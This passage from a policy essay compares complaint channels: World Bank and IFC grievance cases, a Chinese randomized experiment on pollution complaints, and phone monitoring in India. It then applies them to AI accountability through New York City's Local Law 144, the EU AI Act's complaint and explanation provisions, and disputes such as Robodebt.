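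Staying invested does not guarantee a remedy either. In Cambodia, the IFC still had loans to two of the lenders and a stake of about 10% in a third, Amret. When Amret's majority owner sold its shares in January 2025, the IFC committed to keeping its stake for at least two years, partly to uphold environmental and social standards. The IFC therefore had some influence over the lenders when its board decided that the IFC had broken no rules.

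Withdrawing an AI model could similarly leave past harm unrepaired. Suppose a benefits agency has used a scoring model to refuse 3,000 people, and complaints reveal that the model misread their incomes. If the provider withdraws the model, the errors stop, but the 3,000 refusals stand until the agency reopens them. The provider can no longer press the agency to reopen them by threatening to suspend the service. The agency may also buy another model with the same fault, just as China could pay for the resettlement with its own money. If the provider had published the model for anyone to download, it could not withdraw the existing copies.

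But some differences make repair easier. The agency still has the list of people it refused, and it can reverse a refusal without building a house or finding new farmland. A regulator or court may still have power over both organisations after the model is gone. The greater danger, as with an ordinary update, is that the provider keeps no copy of the old version, so nobody can rerun the 3,000 cases. A complaint body should therefore ask for an immediate stop to new decisions and insist that the provider keep the model and its records until the agency has reviewed its earlier decisions.

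### Leverage, publicity and who decides

| Case | When people complained | Who could provide the remedy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qinghai | Before the Bank paid | The board, by refusing the money | China withdrew the component |
| Olkaria | After the move | KenGen and the lenders | Agreement reached, completion disputed |
| REGROW | During the project | Mainly the Tanzanian government | Funding ended, repair disputed |
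| Cambodia | After borrowers had lost land | The lenders, with pressure from the IFC | Help for 18 people, finding rejected |

The cases suggest that leverage matters most when complainants want to prevent something. In Qinghai the board only had to withhold money. In the other three cases someone had to build, pay for or return something, and the World Bank Group could not do all of that alone.

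Publicity seems to help, but it isn't always enough. Campaigners drew wide attention to Qinghai and REGROW, and the Bank stopped funding both. The Cambodian case also attracted press coverage and protests, yet the board rejected the finding and has not reversed its decision. Publicity may work better when there is a single project to stop than when a complaint threatens a whole line of business.

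Over 20 years the IFC has lent $6.2 billion to about 330 microfinance and small-business lenders in 95 countries. If the board had accepted in the Cambodian case that the Sustainability Policy protects borrowers, the IFC could have faced similar complaints about many of these lenders. The Karot finding concerned only one hydropower project, and the board approved a plan for it less than three weeks later. There is no proof that cost influenced the board, which may have found the IFC's interpretation more convincing. But the board both decided whether the IFC had broken its rules and had to answer for the consequences. An AI company whose board can overrule its complaint office would have the same conflict of interest, especially if a complaint concerned a model that most of its products depend on.

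Four chosen cases can't establish any of this, partly because they are well known for something unusual that happened in them. The Bank's funding ended in two of the four, whereas only about 1% of closed complaints in Accountability Counsel's data could have led to a change in a project. The cases also differ in too many ways to isolate one cause. Qinghai combined an early complaint, a famous political dispute and opposition from the Bank's largest shareholder, any of which might have decided the outcome.

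Accountability Counsel's records would allow a better test. Researchers could take every complaint that led to a finding and record how much money the bank still had to pay out, how much press coverage the case received before the finding, and who had to approve the remedy. They could then check which of these factors predicted whether complainants got what they asked for. They would need to ask the complainants, since at Olkaria the official record lists every action as complete.

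## Studies that test whether complaints change behaviour

Even that test would compare complaints only with one another, so it could show which complaints succeed but not what would have happened if nobody had complained. Counts of past cases have the same weakness. People complain most where the harm is worst, so projects with complaints could look worse than others even if every complaint helped. People also complain where campaign groups are active, and those groups lobby governments and talk to journalists as well. If the bank then moves a road, the formal complaint may have contributed little to that decision.

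Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly choosing who faces a complaint. This would be hard to do for dams, but a team in China did it for factories.

### A nationwide experiment on Chinese polluters

China's largest industrial polluters must have monitors that measure their emissions hourly, and regulators and the public can see the readings. *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues, 2024) covered all 24,620 plants in the system, which produce more than 75% of the country's industrial emissions. About a third of the plants still broke a limit in 2019. Regulators told the researchers that local politicians press them not to disrupt production, but that a protest over pollution could end their careers.

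Buntaine and colleagues randomly assigned one-seventh of the plants to public complaints, five-sevenths to private complaints and one-seventh to none. From May to December 2020, an algorithm flagged plants that had broken a limit the day before. Graduate students who did not know which group a plant was in then removed false alarms, such as readings taken after production had stopped. If the plant was in a complaint group, a volunteer complained. Public complaints were posts on Weibo, a social media platform, that tagged the local environmental agency. Private complaints went to the agency by direct message, website or hotline, or to the plant by phone. Public and private complaints used essentially the same wording. Volunteers filed 2,941 complaints in all.

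| Outcome | No complaints | Private complaints | Public complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of breaking a limit on a given day | 0.94% | 24% lower | 62% lower |
| Sulphur dioxide concentration (air) | 132.5 | 4% lower, could be chance | 12% lower |
| Chemical oxygen demand (water pollution) | 59.1 | 1% lower, could be chance | 4% lower, weaker evidence |

These are averages over every plant in each group. Only about a tenth of all the plants committed a verified violation during the experiment, so most plants in the complaint groups never received a complaint.

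Public complaints could have such a large effect because compliance was easy. Almost all the large plants that the researchers visited with inspectors already had the necessary equipment, but some switched it off to save energy. Once it was running again, emissions often fell far below the limit.

The drop in violations came mainly from plants that had broken a limit in the seven weeks before the experiment. Buntaine and colleagues write that the drop in emissions also came mainly from these plants, but in their estimates, sulphur dioxide emissions fell about as much at plants with no recent violations. Some of those plants may have broken a limit later and received a complaint then.

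### Why public complaints worked better

A public post informs the regulator and the plant at the same time, which might by itself explain its advantage. To check this, Buntaine and colleagues had volunteers complain privately to both in some cases. This had little additional effect, so publicity itself probably mattered.

To test publicity directly, they also hired a promotion company to add about ten "likes" and shares to a randomly chosen half of the public posts. Ordinary posts received an average of 0.66. Regulators replied to about 16% of ordinary posts and 22% of promoted ones. Replies to promoted posts were twice as long on average, counting no reply as zero words, and the share with proof of an on-site inspection rose by more than 60% from a base of about 7%.

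These figures measure the regulators' response, not pollution. However, plants whose first violation drew a promoted post were less likely to offend again than those whose first violation drew an ordinary one. Ten purchased likes were enough to influence where a public agency sent its inspectors, which is also a risk, because a complainant with many followers or a competitor with a small budget could do the same.

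In the published abstract, Buntaine and colleagues conclude that public complaints seem to shift regulators' attention from economic growth to preventing unrest. Two other results support this. Agency heads further into their terms, and so closer to a possible promotion, responded more to public complaints. The public posts also did not prompt other citizens to complain, so regulators were probably reacting to the risk of wider anger rather than to an increase in complaints. Threatening to tell higher officials or a newspaper made no detectable difference, although some of those estimates are imprecise.

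Buntaine and colleagues also found no increase in missing hours of data or suspiciously low readings, which could have been signs that plants were tampering with their monitors instead of cutting pollution.

### Did other plants pollute more?

If inspectors have limited time, complaints about one plant may let another pollute freely. To test this, the researchers also varied the share of plants in the complaint groups. They assigned 95% of plants to complaint groups in 60% of China's prefectures (large administrative areas around cities), and 70% of plants in the rest.

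Plants in the no-complaint group broke limits about equally often in prefectures with more complaints and in those with fewer. Air-quality stations outside the monitoring system recorded sulphur dioxide levels about 3.5% lower in the prefectures with more complaints, though the evidence for this difference is weak. Buntaine and colleagues conclude that more pollution elsewhere did not offset the improvements.

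That is probably right, but the estimate is imprecise enough to be consistent with a rise of around half in violations by untreated plants. Every prefecture also had many plants in the complaint groups, so the experiment can't show how untreated plants would have behaved in a place with no extra complaints.

### Statistical studies of the World Bank's complaint bodies

Studies of the World Bank lack random assignment. Graham and Zvobgo (2018), in *The World Bank as an Enforcer of Human Rights*, analysed 239 complaints to the Inspection Panel and the CAO that had ended by May 2017. They compared complaints that a non-governmental organisation (NGO) had filed or signed with those that no NGO had, controlling for differences such as the type of project and the harm alleged. They made the same comparison for complaints from Indigenous communities.

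| Estimated chance of | Without an NGO | With an NGO | Not Indigenous | Indigenous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal acknowledgement of harm | 28% | 37% (could be chance) | 26% | 46% |
| Change to the project | 32% | 47% | 30% | 64% |
| Compensation | 7.5% | 25% | 13% | 23% (could be chance) |

These rates of project change are far higher than the roughly 1% of closed complaints in Accountability Counsel's data, mainly because Graham and Zvobgo counted any change the Bank required in response to a complaint, including extra environmental monitoring.

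Some of the NGOs' advantage may come from choosing strong cases, as it may in Accountability Counsel's data. NGO staff told Graham and Zvobgo in interviews that they screen complaints for merit. One Ukrainian group phones the people affected, asks for documents and visits the site before it agrees to help.

Graham and Zvobgo tried to separate this screening from the help that NGOs give. They scored each complaint on features such as whether it included maps or data, cited specific Bank policies and linked a breach of those policies to the harm. The score accounted for very little of the NGOs' advantage, which suggests that they don't succeed mainly by writing better complaints. The rest of the advantage could come from choosing stronger cases or from putting public pressure on the Bank, but we can't tell which from this study.

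For Indigenous communities, Graham and Zvobgo point to the Bank's policies, which set stricter requirements for projects on Indigenous land and so give complainants more possible violations to cite. *The World Bank as an enforcer of human rights* (Zvobgo and Graham 2020), the published version of the study, extends this argument to forced resettlement and severe environmental damage, which also have special policies. The 2018 results for resettlement are consistent with it. The Bank's policies require compensation for displaced people, and complaints about displacement were much more likely to win compensation. But the statistical controls cover the kind of harm alleged, not its severity, so some of these complaints may have succeeded because the harm was worse.

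This study covers only complaints, so it shows which complaints do well, not whether complaining works better than staying silent. Evidence on the Bank's later lending is more relevant to that second question. Graham and Zvobgo cite Mark Buntaine's *Accountability in Global Governance* (2015) as evidence that campaign groups' use of the two bodies has changed the Bank's lending patterns. They also describe a complaint about a road project in Uganda whose workers had committed sexual assaults. The government compensated survivors and prosecuted those responsible, and from 2016 the Bank withheld new lending to Uganda while reviewing its projects there.

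A change in lending after a complaint may have other causes. The Bank might have cut its lending anyway because of the scandal behind the complaint, a change of government or a press campaign. To isolate the complaint's effect, researchers would need to find countries with equally harmful projects where nobody complained, but the Bank may never have heard about the harm in those places.

### Phoning people instead of waiting for them

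An institution can also contact the people affected and ask what happened. Muralidharan, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) argue in *Improving Last-Mile Service Delivery Using Phone-Based Monitoring* that complaint hotlines are underused and attract an unrepresentative group of callers. India's subsidised food programme serves hundreds of millions of people, and by one estimate 32% of the food never reaches them. Yet the programme registered only 8,292 complaints between 2012 and 2016.

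Muralidharan and colleagues tested the use of phone calls to monitor officials in the Indian state of Telangana, which in 2018 tried to give about $0.9 billion to 5.7 million farmers before the monsoon. Local agricultural officers handed out paper cheques at village meetings. The researchers randomly chose 122 of the 498 officers, and the state told each of them that a call centre would phone at least 100 of their farmers. The callers would ask whether the cheque had come, when it came and whether anyone had demanded a bribe. The officers and their supervisors would receive a report with ratings. The researchers measured the results with bank records of every cheque, not with the calls.

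In the other officers' areas, 69% of farmers had cashed their cheques by the time the monsoon arrived, and 83% eventually did. Announcing the calls raised these shares by 2.4 and 1.3 percentage points. The second increase meant that 7.8% fewer farmers, or about 17,800 people, never received their money. The calls cost about $36,000 and got roughly an extra $1 million to farmers. The poorest quarter of farmers, by land owned, had the largest increase in the share who eventually cashed their cheques, probably because wealthier farmers could track down a missing cheque themselves.

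The reports can't have caused this improvement, because they went out in July, after farmers had cashed 95% of the cheques they would ever cash. The officers evidently worked harder because they expected someone to check. Like the Chinese experiment, this one shows that scrutiny changes behaviour, but not that new information led anyone to correct a fault. It also didn't compare the calls with a complaint hotline.

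Phone calls also miss people: only 61% of the farmers had a number on file, and the call centre completed fewer than half of the interviews it attempted. Cheque delivery improved even for farmers without a listed number. Farmers' answers about whether they had cashed a cheque matched the bank's records 89% of the time. But when the researchers used the calls to rank two officers in the same district, the bank records gave the opposite order in 31% of cases, mostly because the samples were small. Muralidharan and colleagues therefore consider the calls good enough for deciding which officers to push harder, but perhaps not for deciding which ones to suspend.

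### Which results could apply to AI

The Chinese complaints gave regulators no new information about pollution, because the monitors had already recorded every violation. The experiment therefore tests whether complaints get rules enforced, not whether they detect harm. Its results would apply most directly to an AI system with a measured fault and a clear legal limit. Suppose a law capped the share of wrong answers that a benefits chatbot could give, and an independent monitor published the actual share every day. A public complaint about a breach could then push a reluctant regulator to act. But when someone complains that a model misjudged her, the regulator usually has no such measurement and must first find out whether she is right.

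The size of the effect also depends on how easy the fault is to fix. A deployer that stopped staff reviews of its system's decisions in order to save money could restart them within days, much as the factories switched their equipment back on. A provider that doesn't know why its model misjudges older applicants can't fix the problem as quickly, however many people have the same complaint.

Publicity probably matters to AI regulators too, since any agency with more cases than it can investigate has a reason to start with those that attract attention. The effect may be weaker where officials are less afraid of protests. It is also harder to complain publicly about one's own life. The Chinese volunteers complained about factories, used a script and revealed nothing about their backgrounds, whereas someone refused a disability benefit would have to reveal private details. A complaint body could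 instead publish each complaint without the person's name and show whether the regulator had replied. The Chinese experiment did not test this, and an entry in an official register may worry a regulator less than a post that people are sharing.

Phoning people is easier to apply to AI systems, at least for public agencies that already have their phone numbers. However, the farmers knew whether a cheque had arrived, while someone refused a benefit often can't tell whether the refusal was wrong. Callers could instead ask a random sample of refused applicants for simple facts, such as their income and the number of children at home, and compare the answers with the system's records. This could reveal that a model was misreading incomes even if no applicant had noticed anything wrong.

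## Official complaint channels for AI in New York City and the European Union

New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which covers automated hiring tools, since July 2023, but officials have mostly waited for applicants to contact them. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), it was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring algorithms. An employer that uses such a tool to screen candidates or choose whom to promote must have an independent auditor test it every year, post a summary of the results online and tell candidates about the tool.

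The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.7. US employers and regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so the employer can publish this ratio and keep using the tool. A rejected woman could still bring a case under other discrimination laws. Under Local Law 144 she can report only a missing audit, summary or notice, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). DCWP enforces the law and can impose penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

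### Two complaints in two years

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DCWP received two complaints about hiring tools in that time, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026).

One reason is that the city lost complaints. The auditors made test calls to 311, the city's line for enquiries and complaints, and 75% never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). A vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, puts the number of calls at 12, which would mean that nine did not reach the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that operators often sent callers to other agencies and told one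 to complain to the employer. The city's system did not record most of the calls as complaints about hiring tools.

With only twelve calls, the true share of lost calls could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 95%. But lost calls can't be the main reason there were only two complaints. If both came through 311, and 311 lost three in four, then about eight people tried to complain in two years, in a city of more than eight million.

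Cunningham and Witt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* that DCWP had not checked whether 311 was passing these complaints on. In June 2025, just before the audit period ended, DCWP Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga told the City Council that the department had not received a significant number of complaints (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). Mayuga also said that DCWP was not an expert in AI or discrimination and that the administration in office when the law passed had given it no new resources.

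### Why applicants rarely complained

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students acted as job seekers and looked for audits and notices from 391 employers, about five months after the law took effect. They found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). The researchers could not conclude from this that most of the employers were breaking the law. Some may not have used a hiring tool at all. Others may have used one and decided that the law did not cover it, sent their notices by email, or posted the audit where the students could not find it. The researchers used the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can't tell an employer that is breaking the law from one that the law doesn't cover.

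Much of the uncertainty comes from how the law defines a hiring tool. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. So two employers can use the same product and the law may cover only one of them, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Applicants can't see that process, and the law gives them no formal way to challenge an employer who decides that a tool isn't covered.

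This makes what Felstiner and colleagues call naming very difficult. An employer that illegally gives no notice also deprives the applicant of the best evidence that there was something to complain about. The journalist Hilke Schellmann made a similar point in Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*, saying that job seekers are rejected, hear nothing or reach the next round without knowing why.

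An applicant who works all this out still has little to gain. The employer may have to pay a penalty and post the missing audit, but it does not have to reconsider her application. According to *Null Compliance*, Local Law 144 also does not give job seekers their own right to sue.

### One problem or seventeen

Besides taking complaints, DCWP reviewed the bias audits that 32 companies had posted and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper. These concerned the quality, data and methods of the bias audits, the independence of the people who did them, and how companies had posted the results.

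We can't conclude that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law, because one company may have had several problems and nobody has confirmed that all 17 were violations. The sample also leaves out employers that published no audit, which are the most likely to have ignored the law. The 32 names came from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union that identified companies with published audits.

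A review of 32 sets of documents found more possible violations than two years of relying on complaints. Cunningham and Witt conclude that violations are often found only through structured reviews. That is convincing for this law, because few applicants would notice that a bias audit used the wrong data. But inspectors also need to know what to look for. DCWP read the same documents and missed nearly all the possible violations. It had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

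Accounts differ on whether DCWP could have done more. *Null Compliance* attributes the reliance on complaints to the law, which the researchers read as giving the department no power to investigate proactively. Timko and Schmidt report that the law allows proactive enforcement but that DCWP rarely used it. The department could evidently read public documents without waiting for a complaint, but it may need stronger powers to find out what an employer uses when the employer has published nothing.

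### What the city has changed

DCWP accepted 10 of the audit's 13 recommendations and part of another, according to Timko and Schmidt. It promised clearer instructions for complainants, training for staff, and tracking of each complaint from intake to enforcement. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up ways of finding violations that didn't depend on complaints, or to fully investigate the problems the auditors had found. The department argued that its resources were limited and that there was no evidence of widespread violations. The second argument is weak, since DCWP had neither a working complaint line nor a reliable review that could have produced such evidence.

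Sam Levine, formerly head of consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission, took over the department in early 2026 and has more money, more staff and a new research division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), which advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. But the department is also pursuing personalised pricing, hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel, so hiring tools will get only part of its attention.

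On 25 November 2025 the City Council voted 48 to 0 for a bill under which a new office would take complaints about the city's own algorithms and carry out corrective action, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 199*. Another bill, described in intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026), would create an AI oversight office inside DCWP with an online complaint portal. It was still in committee in June 2026. That office could recommend enforcement but not impose penalties, according to Hoodline. Complainants could use the portal instead of going through 311 operators, but it would not help applicants who don't know that a tool screened them.

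Two other states have put more emphasis on telling people when AI is used. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and required them to notify employees when they use AI in employment decisions, although the state has postponed its detailed rules on notices. From October 2027, Connecticut will require written notices that name the tool, its purpose, the data it uses and a contact at the deployer. But as Cunningham and Witt note, Connecticut dropped a requirement to state the main reasons for a rejection. Those reasons would have helped applicants judge whether they had grounds to complain more than any other information required in the earlier drafts.

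### What Articles 85, 86 and 87 of the EU AI Act provide

The EU AI Act has a much broader complaint procedure than New York's. Article 85 lets any person or organisation complain to a market surveillance authority if they have grounds to think someone has broken the Act. Complainants need not have been harmed, so a trade union or a campaign group can complain based on its own research. The authority must take complaints into account in its surveillance work and handle them under its own procedures. Article 85 sets no deadline for an answer and doesn't oblige the authority to investigate each complaint.

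Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer. It applies to most "high-risk" systems that directly affect people's lives, including those used for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. If a benefits agency relies on such a system to refuse someone, and she believes the refusal harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This could help her with both naming and blaming, because she might learn that the system had misread her income. But she has to ask first, the agency writes the explanation, and Article 86 does not entitle her to learn how the system treated anyone else.

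Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The directive protects people from retaliation for reporting breaches they learned about through their work, and also protects job applicants who report breaches they discovered during recruitment. It does not protect a benefit claimant or a chatbot user who complains.

None of these articles gives complainants a right to compensation or a new decision, because the Act regulates AI systems much as EU law regulates toys and machinery. When an authority learns of a dangerous toy, it can make the manufacturer fix or withdraw it and pay a fine. That protects other children, but the authority does not decide what the manufacturer owes a child already hurt. AI authorities have similar powers to request corrective measures and impose penalties, and they can obtain documentation, data sets and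 source code, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. Someone who wants money or a reversed decision has to use another law, and Article 85 leaves that option open.

### Three ways to report to the AI Office

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises some AI systems itself. It began enforcing the AI Act alongside national authorities on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It has opened three reporting tools, each for a different group of people.

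Members of the public can use the AI Act Complaint Tool to complain about AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model (one that can perform many kinds of task), and about systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. Complaints about other systems go to national authorities, so someone harmed by a chatbot may have to find out who built its model before they know where to complain. Some exceptions apply, and the tool lists fewer of them than the amended Act does, according to the trade site PPC Land.

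The AI Office has a way to handle misdirected complaints, which New York's 311 operators seem to have lacked. It tells complainants when a case is outside its remit and, if they agree, may forward it to the national market surveillance authority or to a body that protects fundamental rights, but the European Commission does not promise to forward every such complaint.

Complainants can write in any official EU language. They must describe the alleged breach in detail, say where it happened, and give their name and contact details. The Commission says it needs these details to assess and handle complaints properly. Anyone may complain under Article 85, so the Commission has little need for a name to decide whether someone is entitled to complain. It does need a way to ask follow-up questions, but its whistleblower tool already has a secure inbox through which people can answer anonymously.

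A separate channel serves downstream providers, the companies that build AI systems on someone else's general-purpose model. Under Article 89(2), they can complain that the model's provider has broken its duties under Articles 53 to 55. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lists these duties, which include technical documentation, a copyright policy, a public summary of the training data and, for the most advanced models, assessing and reducing systemic risks. A company must explain why it qualifies, give reasons for the complaint and enough information to assess it, and email a signed form.

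This channel could help where providers and deployers blame each other. A company that sells a benefits chatbot to 50 cities may be the first to notice that the underlying model fails the same way in all of them. But the channel covers only the model provider's duties under those three articles, so the company would have to link the fault to a breach of one of them, such as inadequate documentation.

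The company must also give its name, and the provider it accuses may read the complaint. According to PPC Land, the channel's privacy statement gives the parties concerned access to the file so that they can defend themselves. The Commission keeps the file for ten years after closing it. Letting the provider see the evidence is fair, but a small company that depends on that provider's model may prefer to stay silent. The privacy statement covers only this channel, but people who use the public tool can't be sure that confidential treatment will hide their identity from the company they accuse.

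The third tool is for whistleblowers, people with a professional connection to the companies that the AI Office supervises. It is the only one of the three that accepts anonymous reports. Insiders have good reason to want anonymity, and they may know about faults that no user could see. But people who have been harmed also face retaliation, as the banks' record shows, and they cannot report to the AI Office anonymously.

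The Commission's description of the public tool includes no figures on complaints received. A count would mean little yet, because the authorities started enforcing the rules only in August.

### Missing authorities and postponed rules

Member states had to designate their market surveillance authorities by 2 August 2025. In mid-April 2026, the Commission's list of national contact points named bodies in only eight of the 27 countries, and in three of those (Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain) the decision was not yet final. France, Germany and Poland were among the countries with none listed. The named bodies varied widely, from Italy's cybersecurity agency to Latvia's consumer rights centre.

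The list is an imperfect measure of readiness. A country may have chosen an authority before the list showed it, and more countries may have chosen one since April. But a named contact point may also have nobody free to read complaints. The European Commission said in its August statement that effective enforcement would depend on states properly designating and funding their authorities.

Complainants also need a rule to cite. In July 2026 the EU adopted an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, and PPC Land reports that the agreement behind it pushed the deadlines for high-risk systems back to 2027. People can already complain about practices the Act prohibits, such as harmful manipulation and some unfair scoring of individuals, or about a chatbot that does not disclose that it is AI. A job applicant misjudged by a screening program has much less to cite for now, because most of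 the duties that would protect her, including the deployer's duty to tell her that such a system was involved, are in the high-risk rules. Article 86's right to an explanation may also be of little use until those rules apply, since it covers only high-risk systems.

### How the AI channels compare with the banks'

The AI channels are easier to enter than the banks' complaint bodies but give complainants a much smaller part in what follows.

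| | Inspection Panel | Local Law 144 | AI Act, Article 85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may complain | Two or more affected people, or their representative | The public | Any person or organisation |
| What they must allege | Harm linked to a breach of Bank policy | A missing bias audit, summary or notice | A breach of the Act |
| Penalties available | None | Up to $1,500 per violation per day | Fines and periodic penalties |
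| Complainants' part after filing | Possible mediation, consultation on the action plan | No guaranteed part | No guaranteed part |
| What a successful complaint can achieve | Mediated terms, or promises by managers | The missing audit, summary or notice | A corrected or withdrawn system |

If someone reports a biased hiring tool to an EU authority, the authority may stop its use without ever replying to them. That may be enough for a complainant who mainly wants to protect others.

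But the AI channels are better protected against a decision like the one in the Cambodian microfinance case, because a company's board cannot overrule DCWP or a market surveillance authority, although it can challenge their decisions in court. The protection is less certain when a public agency deploys the AI system. The AI Act requires national authorities to be independent, but a government may still be reluctant to fund one that investigates its own benefits office.

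Another advantage of these channels is that they require little money or effort. A complainant can fill in a form without hiring a lawyer or first raising the matter with the company. Complaints also reduce the authority's need to search for violations, just as fire-alarm oversight does for Congress.

The right of anyone to complain may matter even more, because it partly makes up for victims' inability to see what happened. The students who checked 391 employers had not lost jobs to a hiring algorithm, but they learned things that no single applicant could have known. Under Article 85, a university or trade union could test a system from the outside and file a complaint without representing a particular victim. The channel therefore depends less on victims, though it favours the harms that such organisations choose to study.

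These complaints can lead to fines. According to PPC Land, the AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for most breaches. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum fine under Local Law 144 at $547,500 a year, and notes that publishing evidence of bias could expose an employer to a much more expensive discrimination case.

How much a fine deters depends on the chance of getting caught. New York City received an average of one complaint a year, so if 1,000 employers were breaking the law, each had about a one-in-1,000 chance of being reported in a given year. Even if every complaint had led to the maximum penalty, breaking the law would have cost each employer an average of about $550 a year, probably far less than an independent audit. On the same assumptions, a company with a turnover of €10 billion would pay an average of €300,000 a year under the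 AI Act. Larger fines can make up for some missing complaints, but only if authorities are willing to impose them.

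## Complaints about debt notices, insurance denials and self-driving cars

Few people have used the official AI channels yet, but people have disputed automated decisions for years through other routes, such as ombudsmen, insurers' appeals processes, safety regulators and courts. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* compares 43 disputes over AI systems.

### How organisations respond to challenges

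The researchers took candidate cases from a public database of AI incidents, two earlier academic collections and news coverage. They searched the database for words such as "protest", "petition" and "lawsuit". After removing duplicates they had 87 cases, and they kept those in which identifiable people made specific demands of an identifiable organisation. They stopped at 43, when further cases added nothing new to their categories. Many of the 43 are lawsuits, strikes or campaigns rather than complaints to a standing body.

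Most organisations resisted, and the researchers sorted their responses into six kinds.

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Deny responsibility | Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions |
| Deny or play down the harm | An executive at NEDA, a US eating disorder organisation, accused a user of inventing complaints about its chatbot |
| Restrict who can complain, or where | Clearview AI, a facial recognition company based in New York, argued that an Illinois privacy law did not apply to it |
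| Defend the system | Arkansas officials called an algorithm that cut people's home care "much more objective" than human assessors |
| Keep the system secret | Idaho claimed that its formula for setting Medicaid care budgets was a trade secret |
| Concede a little, or delay | Idaho agreed in 2017 to replace the formula, and in 2025 a court held the state in contempt over the delays |

The IFC's argument that its Sustainability Policy did not cover Cambodian borrowers would fit the third row.

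The researchers coded the organisation as having abandoned the system or project in 16 of the 43 cases and repaired it in another five. The people affected got money or had their previous position restored, for example through corrected exam grades, in only seven. That count may be too high, because it includes compensation in a wage case against McDonald's that the researchers elsewhere describe as ongoing. Six cases produced little or nothing, and seven were still unresolved with no other result. Organisations therefore stopped or repaired their systems about three times as often as they made up for the harm already done.

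A search for "protest" and "lawsuit" finds disputes that reached the news, and the researchers acknowledge that it misses quieter ones. Someone who wrote to a company, got no answer and gave up would not be in the data. We therefore can't treat 21 out of 43 as the chance that a complaint will change an AI system.

The researchers also identified five factors that seemed to affect the result: how clearly people could trace the harm to someone, how united and visible the complainants were, what it would cost the organisation to change, whether anyone could enforce a decision, and how complainants framed the problem. They argue that strength in one can't make up for weakness in another. Two disputes that both involved well-documented harm and organised complainants ended differently. Authors whose pirated books Anthropic had used for training sued the company in a US court and won a settlement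 of at least $1.5 billion. Several European authorities fined Clearview AI for its use of people's images, but the company has largely avoided paying because it has no office or assets in the EU.

Disputes ended quickly when the harm was obvious and the organisation had an easy alternative. Stanford's hospital used an algorithm that left frontline staff out of the first round of COVID-19 vaccinations, and replaced it with human decisions within days. The British government went back to teachers' assessments days after an algorithm lowered nearly 40% of A-level grades.

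The researchers derived these factors from the same 43 cases, so others still need to test them on new cases. Australia's Robodebt scheme is a useful first test because it is not in their sample and most of the factors seemed to favour the people who complained about it.

### Robodebt: a watchdog that accepted the agency's account

In July 2016 the Australian government introduced an automated system, which the press called Robodebt, to recover welfare benefits it believed it had overpaid. The system used no machine learning. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods, often a whole year. The system's central fault was that it divided the total evenly between the fortnights unless the person supplied better records.

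Suppose a woman is out of work for 13 fortnights, reports no income and correctly receives benefits. She then earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the other 13 fortnights of the year. Her annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system would count A$1,000 of income in each fortnight when she truthfully reported none, and calculate a debt. Averaging is accurate only for people with steady incomes, and many people claim benefits because their income is unsteady.

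People easily noticed this harm because they received a demand for money, but disputing it was harder. The government had previously asked employers for wage records, but under the new system the people accused had to find them. According to The Mandarin's *Centrelink's debt recovery system*, the letters at first left out the helpline number for these debts, and people who complained had struggled to get a clear explanation from Centrelink, the government's welfare service.

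Many of them then complained to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies. The office received 331 complaints about these debts between November 2016 and March 2017, according to the Parliament of Australia. Computerworld's *Ombudsman* reports that all contacts about Centrelink rose by 87%, from 835 in the month before the system began to 1,563. Louise Macleod, a former senior official in the office, later told a royal commission that the jump in complaints triggered an investigation, according to InDaily's *Surge in Centrelink robodebt complaints a ‘red flag’ for watchdog* (2023). The investigation began in January 2017 and the report came out on 10 April.

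A few hundred complaints were enough to raise the alarm because they all reached one office, concerned one system and described much the same problem. Nobody needed to work out whether one group was complaining too often.

The resulting report, *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), criticised the scheme's fairness, transparency and usability. The Register's *Ombudsman slams Centrelink debt recovery system* (2017) summarises other failings, including inadequate testing and poor staff training, and says the department knew averaging was risky but used it anyway. The department accepted the recommendations and, for example, gave people 28 days instead of 21 to answer the first letter.

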